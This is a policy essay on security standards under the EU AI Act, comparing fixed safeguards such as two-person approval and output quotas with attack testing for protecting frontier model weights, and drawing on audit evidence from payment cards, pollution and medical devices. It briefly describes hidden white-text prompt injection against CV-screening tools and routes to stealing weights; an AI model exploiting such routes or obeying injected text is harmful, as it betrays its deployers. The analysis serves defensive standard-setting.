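The two-person rule prescribes a safeguard, which makes it fairly easy to check. A standard could instead prescribe a result, for example that an attacker with €1 million and one hijacked account must have less than a 5% chance of obtaining the weights. The provider could then use whatever methods worked best and change them as attacks changed. But supporting such a claim by testing would take at least 59 independent attacks, all unsuccessful. Most providers would therefore probably offer an argument instead, and the auditor would have to judge how convincing it was.

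Prescribed safeguards become outdated, and a numeric limit can become unsafe without anyone noticing. For example, RAND suggests that one way to limit theft is to let a researcher take out no more than one gigabyte of output a month. At that rate, one person would need 83 years to take a one-terabyte model, but a thief controlling 50 such accounts would need 20 months. RAND adds that a stolen model may still work well with only four bits of each weight. If the original uses sixteen, the thief needs a quarter of the data, and the 50 accounts could take it in five months. RAND therefore recommends a wide safety margin and warns that the approach may stop working if much smaller models become dangerous.

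A limit relative to the size of the model would last longer. RAND suggests, again as an example, that total output from the weights' secure environment should stay below 1% of their size per year. This conflicts with its example of a one-gigabyte monthly quota, because fifty researchers with that quota could together output 600 gigabytes a year, or 60% of a one-terabyte model. The most important detail for a standard to include with the monthly figure is whether it applies to each researcher or to all of them together.

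Fixed safeguards can also penalise a better design. Suppose a developer builds a system in which no employee can read the weights and researchers can send only approved types of query. A second approver would add little security, but a strict two-person rule would still require one.

### Combining the two

A standard could set a short list of fixed safeguards and also require attack tests. The list would address known problems, such as administrators sharing a password, without the expense of an elite testing team. Testers would then look for weaknesses the list had missed. RAND argues that better protection against malicious software does not make up for an unlocked data centre, so a provider should have to pass both parts.

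The same tests could determine when a provider may replace a listed safeguard. The developer whose employees cannot read the weights could skip two-person approval if testers with a hijacked account tried every route and still could not obtain the weights. This would be stricter than the Code, which allows any substitute that achieves a broadly worded objective.

Drafters could keep a requirement current for longer by moving the details that date fastest into a dated technical annex. The main text would define the attacker, the scope and the kind of test. The annex would list the current limits and attack methods, with a date by which the committee has to review them. Thiergart and colleagues use a similar structure, quoting NIST's existing controls word for word and adding only the guidance and values that an AI developer needs. They can therefore revise their part without rewriting the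 catalogue. NIST is developing its own additions to the same catalogue for AI systems and plans to include model weights.

This would be harder in EU law, because the presumption depends on citation. If a committee could change the annex after citation, a private body could change the legal effect of the standard without the Commission's review. But if every change needed a new citation, the annex might be out of date before it took legal effect. Drafters could publish the annex as a separate part, as they did with the parts of EN 18031, so that the Commission would need to assess and replace only that part.

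A commitment to regular review is also hard to keep. NIST's *Assessing Enhanced Security Requirements for Controlled Unclassified Information* (2026) replaced a version that was four years old, even though NIST does not need the Commission's approval. Making an annex expire automatically would put pressure on the committee, but if the committee was late, providers would lose their presumption of conformity.

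### State attackers

Capable states are the hardest attackers for any fixed list to cover, because the people who write it can only include what they know. According to RAND, leading state attackers have large numbers of zero-days, which are software flaws unknown to the maker, and other capabilities that may be years ahead of public knowledge. They can also read the standard to learn what every compliant company has protected, then look for weaknesses it doesn't cover. Ordinary criminals have also found unexpected ways in, as when thieves entered the network of the American retailer Target through its heating and air-conditioning system and took the data of 110 million customers.

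A state could defeat the two-person rule by bribing one approver and threatening the other. It could also tamper with the hardware that handles the decrypted weights, which would require no approval request. A company's security claim may also exclude the more dangerous insiders. Anthropic's 2025 standard excluded employees who had access to the weights or could request it, along with state attackers who specifically target the company. So its two-person rule helps mainly against someone who has hijacked a single account.

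Attack tests are also much weaker evidence here. The calculation with five failed attempts assumes a fixed chance of success, but an intelligence service with years to work can study the defences, wait for a suitable flaw and try again. No commercial tester has a billion dollars or a store of zero-days. Experts also disagree about what to put on the list. Some told RAND that its measures against criminal groups would stop every attacker, while others said that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state.

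Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help, and whether several encryption devices in a row can secure a long-distance connection against a state. Their first draft concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as shielded buildings and chips that protect the weights even from the rest of the computer. An auditor can check whether a developer has put these measures in place, but not yet whether they would be enough.

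A standard could still be useful if it tested protection against the ten professional attackers described in the Code and required every certificate to specify that threat. A provider that claimed to resist attacks by states would need separate evidence, probably from government testers who know how those attacks work.

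## How well checking against a standard has worked elsewhere

There is little direct evidence on whether audits make frontier developers more secure, so the evidence here comes from other fields, such as payment cards, small-business security, factory pollution and medical devices. In those fields, checking worked best when the test was specific, the company did not choose its own checker, and an independent party repeated some of the checks and acted on the results. Where those conditions were missing, companies often passed despite serious faults.

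### Faults that remain after full compliance

An organisation can fully comply with a security standard and still be insecure. In *Compliance Cautions*, Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues (2020) looked for the problems that would remain if an organisation did everything a standard required and nothing else. They examined three American standards: the tax authority's rules for protecting tax records, the card industry's PCI DSS, and one part of the rules for the electricity grid. At least three of the six researchers read each standard line by line. The team then asked four experts who worked with these standards to assess a sample of the problems, weighted towards the most serious.

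| Standard | Requirements | Problems found | Assessed by experts | Confirmed | Plausible | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax records | 309 | 81 | 20 | 17 | 1 | 2 |
| Payment cards | 851 | 46 | 20 | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| Electricity grid | 79 | 21 | 9 | 1 | 7 | 1 |
| Total | 1,239 | 148 | 49 | 36 | 10 | 3 |

In about half of the 148 problems, the standard described a procedure in too little detail for it to be secure. For example, the tax rules required organisations to list the devices on their network but did not require them to compare that list with the devices they were supposed to have, so an intruder's computer could end up on the official list. The Code of Practice's register of devices that hold model weights could fail in the same way if a provider recorded whatever it found.

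Seven of the 21 problems in the grid standard involved vague exceptions such as "when feasible", which resemble the exception in prEN 18282 for techniques that are "not reasonably attainable". The card standard covered only the part of the network that held card data, so a company could pass while leaving the rest open, and an intruder could start there. A provider that applied prEN 18282 without separate conventional cybersecurity would have a similar gap.

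Some rules even made security worse. The tax rules required regular password changes, which encourage people to write their passwords down. Two clauses in the card standard added checks only for companies that had installed a particular safeguard, so a company could avoid the checks by not installing it.

The 36 expert confirmations are less conclusive than they appear, because 35 of them concern tax records and payment cards. The grid expert, who had helped write the grid standards, confirmed only one of nine problems and pointed out that other standards in the same series cover some of the gaps. But the experts found it hard to ignore the extra safeguards in their own organisations, so they may have rejected problems that would be real elsewhere. Stevens and colleagues also did not count breaches or compare these organisations with others that followed no standard, so their results show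 that compliance can leave gaps, but not whether the standards did more good than harm.

Reporting the gaps was also difficult. The card industry's standards council told the researchers that the next version of its standard would cover the whole network. The researchers contacted the tax authority nine times over three months and received only automatic replies.

### Scanners that certified a broken shop

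Even a good standard depends on the people who apply it. Most online shops that take card payments are never audited, but instead fill in a questionnaire and pay a company to scan their website every quarter.

*Security Certification in Payment Card Industry* (Rahaman, Wang and Yao, 2020) tested the scanning companies on an online shop built with 35 deliberate faults. A scanner could detect 29 of these from outside, and the card industry's rules required the shop to fix 26. Six companies scanned the shop, four of them approved by the industry's council. After each scan, the researchers fixed only what the company insisted on and requested another scan, until the shop passed.

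All six companies certified the shop while it still had serious faults. The best scanner found 21 of the 29 detectable faults and left seven in the certified shop. The weakest found seven and left 25. None of the six objected to the shop accepting login details over an unencrypted connection.

Some of these failures occurred after the scanners had detected the problem. All six detected that the shop's database was reachable from the internet. The scanning guidelines call for a fail in that case, but only two companies required the researchers to block the access. Price was not a reliable guide to quality either. Two of the companies used the same scanning system and got the same results, but one charged $495 a year and the other $2,995.

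A scanning company has a commercial reason to be lenient, because a shop that keeps failing can switch to another company. The council tests scanning companies before approving them, changes the tests to stop companies from preparing for them, and warns or removes companies after feedback from customers. But this feedback is unlikely to reveal leniency, because a shop has little reason to complain that it passed too easily.

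Rahaman and colleagues then examined 1,203 live websites that took card payments, testing for only 17 kinds of fault to avoid disrupting them. Of these sites, 86% had at least one fault that should have prevented certification. This figure needs some caution because the researchers did not check whether the sites were certified, but assumed they were because banks require it. One fault also accounts for much of the total, as 63% of the sites loaded programs from other websites without checking that nobody had altered them. More direct dangers were rarer. About 14% of the sites did not redirect visitors to an encrypted connection, 5% exposed a database to the internet, and none accepted the default database password.

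The questionnaire is even harder to check. A scanner could automatically verify the answers to only 31 of the 340 questions in its most comprehensive version. The CV-screening company will be in a similar position under the AI Act's internal control procedure, but it won't even have a scanning company to probe its product.

Larger merchants also need an on-site audit, which the researchers did not test. These audits can fail too. Auditors certified the retailer Target in September 2013, two months before thieves got into its network through a heating and air-conditioning contractor.

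### What five basic safeguards can stop

The evidence for Cyber Essentials, a British certification scheme, is more encouraging. The scheme requires firewalls, secure settings, limits on access, protection against malicious software, and prompt updates. *Basic Cyber Hygiene*, by Such, Ciholas and colleagues, estimates how much these safeguards achieve by comparing 200 software flaws, randomly selected from the 10,488 published over two years, with the systems of four small and medium-sized firms.

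Of the 200 flaws, 137 affected at least one of the firms. The five safeguards would have fully dealt with 95 of these (69%), partly with 40 (29%) and done nothing about the other two. In 38 of the 40 partial cases, the firm had to wait for somebody else to release a fix. The CV-screening company would face the same problem with a flaw in its licensed model.

An impact evaluation by the UK government reports that 99% of the flaws were mitigated, a figure that counts partial protection as success. The government also paid for the research, as Such, Vidler and colleagues disclose in the original technical report, *Cyber Security Controls Effectiveness* (2015). The safer figure to quote is 69%, though the government's funding does not make the finding wrong.

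The researchers studied the four firms' networks and settings, interviewed staff, and judged whether each safeguard would work if the firm applied it almost perfectly. They did not attack the firms to test this. They considered only flaws that an attacker could exploit remotely with widely available tools. They left out insiders, phishing emails and attackers who target a particular company, which are among the main threats to a frontier developer.

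Starting from real attacks avoids some of these limits. In *Assessing Effectiveness of Cyber Essentials Technical Controls*, Badva, Das Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 45 breaches to find where safeguards could have protected the victims. However, it is easier to see where a safeguard belonged once the attack is over.

For comparison, the UK government surveyed 516 organisations that had never held the certificate. Such a survey can show whether certified organisations do better, but not whether the certificate caused the difference, because careful organisations are probably more likely to apply for it.

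### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The best evidence about auditors' incentives comes from a randomised experiment on factory pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, many highly polluting plants there have needed a yearly environmental audit by a firm they choose and pay. To limit collusion, the rules already barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row and allowed the regulator to strike off firms that filed false reports.

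*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that these rules had not worked. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Most of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Plants paid an average of 24,000 rupees (about $480) for an audit, although a proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000. Some auditors were evidently selling reports without taking all the measurements.

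The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. About half stayed under the old system. For the rest, the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund, high enough to cover the work.
- They sent independent engineers, unannounced, to repeat a random 20% of the readings.
- In the second year, they paid accurate auditors more than inaccurate ones.

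Under the old system, 29% of readings falsely showed a plant within the limits. The new system reduced such false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from hiring better auditors.

The plants also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The share of readings within the legal limits did not rise significantly, because most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which still exceeded the limits. The regulator punished these plants most severely. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of all the plants, so plant owners had good reason to care about an honest report.

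Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. Reported pollution rose sharply when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that the pay helped. They also argue that the changes depend on one another. If a plant can still choose its auditor, for instance, an auditor still benefits from a reputation for leniency, even when somebody repeats a few of the readings.

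Security is harder to re-check than pollution. Two engineers who measure the same chimney ten days apart should get similar results, but two teams that attack the same network may try different routes. If the second team gets in after the first failed, the first may have tested honestly and been unlucky. Re-checks would therefore work best on facts that depend less on the tester's skill, such as whether the access log is complete or whether the provider has fixed the flaws found in its last test.

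### The breast implants that a notified body approved

Notified bodies existed in EU product law long before the AI Act, and their best-known failure involved breast implants. The French manufacturer Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled implants with industrial silicone instead of the approved medical kind. Its notified body, the German certification company TÜV Rheinland, had approved its quality system. TÜV's inspectors visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice, and never looked at its business records or had the implants examined. French authorities discovered the fraud in 2010.

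Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed, sued TÜV for €40,000. She argued that PIP's delivery notes and invoices would have shown which silicone it was buying. In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine products or read business records. But a notified body with evidence that a product might not comply had to take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations. The Court left the question of whether patients could claim damages to national law.

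This rule is weak because a notified body that looks only at what the manufacturer shows it may never find such evidence. The EU tightened its medical device law in 2017, and notified bodies must now make an unannounced visit at least once every five years. Annex VII of the AI Act requires periodic audits and allows extra tests, but does not require unannounced visits. A dishonest provider of a biometric system could prepare a secure version for the audit and sell a less secure one.

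The PIP case shows that a company can keep its quality system approval for years without anyone properly examining its product. However, PIP deceived its inspectors, and one fraud cannot show how often notified bodies miss faults.

### The October 2026 intrusion at Anthropic

Cathedral, a security startup, said in October 2026 that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours. Cathedral said the agents had reached salary records and internal messages, according to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems*. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no model weights, source code or conversations. It said Cathedral had overstated the risk and broken the rules of Anthropic's programme for reporting flaws. Cathedral replied that it had followed research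 standards.

The ISO/IEC 27001 certificate and SOC 2 Type 2 report that Anthropic held in 2025 may not have covered the software that Cathedral used, because a company can limit the scope of both. To find out, a customer would need the certificate's scope statement and the full audit report.

The intrusion shows that a certified company can be breached, which few auditors would dispute. It does not show whether the certificates reduced the number of intrusions. Testing that would require a comparison with similar companies that had no certificates, and there are very few frontier developers to compare. The intrusion is also weak evidence of how well the weights were protected, because the agents may have failed to reach them either because the protection was good or because they never tried.

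The case is more useful as a warning about scope. Article 55 covers the model and its physical infrastructure, but not salary records. Yet a thief could learn from internal messages who approves access to the weights, and guess from salary records who might take a bribe. An audit limited to the servers that hold the weights would miss this route.

### What the AI Act provides

The AI Act meets some of the conditions that helped elsewhere, but not the same ones for both groups.

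| What helped elsewhere | High-risk systems | General-purpose models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| A specific test with a stated result | Depends on the acceptance criteria in prEN 18282 | The Code has checkable safeguards but few pass marks |
| A checker the company did not choose | No outside checker for most listed uses. Biometric providers choose their notified body | Providers choose their testers or use their own staff |
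| Independent re-checks | Authorities can investigate, but the Act does not say how many systems they must re-test | The AI Office can evaluate a model, but has no fixed schedule |
| Penalties | Fines for providers and notified bodies | Fines for providers, but not specifically for their testers |

Penalties are the strongest part of the AI Act's system. A provider or notified body that breaches its duties under the high-risk rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The fine for giving authorities misleading information is up to €7.5 million or 1%. In the American payment card scheme, by contrast, Rahaman and colleagues found no direct legal consequences for a shop that lied in its questionnaire.

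Heavy penalties can also discourage companies from looking for faults. The grid expert told Stevens and colleagues that power companies could face fines even for problems they reported themselves, which gave them a reason to do only the minimum. He suggested dropping those fines and rewarding companies that shared what they had learned. The AI Office could similarly be much more lenient with a provider that finds, reports and fixes a flaw than with one that conceals a test result.

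The choice of checker is a bigger weakness, but it would be fairly easy to correct for general-purpose models. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, for example when the provider's documents don't settle whether the provider complies. The Commission could choose and pay the team, and have a second team repeat part of the work. Testing 5 to 15 providers once a year would cost €5 million to €15 million if each test had the €1 million budget of the Code's outside attacker. The experts might still need the provider's cooperation to test its data centres, because the Act does not expressly let the AI Office enter them.

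Testing every high-risk system this way would be impractical, because there may be thousands. Authorities could instead pick a random sample from the EU database, where providers of most listed systems must register, and repeat the tests from the provider's own file. The CV-screening company would then report its 4% failure rate knowing that an inspector might rerun the same 500 doctored CVs. This would need a standard with a repeatable test, since a general statement that the defences are appropriate would leave an inspector with nothing to rerun.

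### Whether a basic minimum is enough

Defenders of checklists can argue that a modest minimum met by everyone prevents more harm than a demanding standard met by a few. Suppose 1,000 firms each face one attack. A minimum that every firm meets and that stops 60% of attacks would prevent 600, while a standard that stops 95% but that only 20 firms can afford would prevent 19.

Basic safeguards can also work against skilled attackers, because even they use easy routes when companies leave them open. According to the NCSC, the UK's cybersecurity agency, its forerunner investigated attacks by capable groups on several large organisations before Cyber Essentials began. It concluded that, in each case, at least one of the scheme's five safeguards would have stopped the attack from progressing.

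Getting every company to meet the minimum is harder. About 130,000 of Britain's 5.51 million small and medium-sized firms, or 2.4%, have used Cyber Essentials, according to an opinion article in Computer Weekly. A legal duty such as Article 15 reaches more companies than a voluntary certificate does, so a basic checklist could do a lot of good for high-risk systems. For example, hiding white text in a CV is an easy attack, and a partial defence is fairly easy to add, so it would be useful for every hiring tool to have that defence.

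However, a legal reward for meeting a standard can discourage companies from doing more than it requires. *NIST's Software UnStandards* (Choi, 2025) explains that an Ohio law shields businesses from liability for data breaches if they adopt suitable controls, such as those in NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. A company with that protection has less to gain from going further, and the presumption of conformity could have a similar, though weaker, effect. Some organisations still add their own measures where they think the required ones fall short, as *Above and Beyond* (Stevens, Kokulu and colleagues, 2022) describes.

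The case for a common minimum is in one respect even stronger for frontier developers, because a thief who wants a leading model can choose whichever developer is easiest to rob. As an invented example, suppose that each of ten developers has an independent 5% chance per year of having its weights stolen. The chance of at least one theft in a year is then 40%. If two developers reduce their own risk to 1% and the others do nothing, it falls only to 35%. If all ten reduce their risk to 3%, it falls to 26%. Excellent security at two companies may therefore achieve less than moderate improvement at all of them.

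But this works only if the minimum reduces the risk from the people who would try to steal a frontier model. They are likely to include insiders and attackers who target one company for months. Such and colleagues left both groups out of their estimate. There is also much less reason to keep the minimum low, because most frontier developers can pay for a far more demanding test than Cyber Essentials, which has to be affordable for a small hotel. A developer also cannot recall stolen weights, whereas a firm whose computers fail can often restore them from a backup. A common standard for these companies would therefore have to start well above the five basic safeguards.
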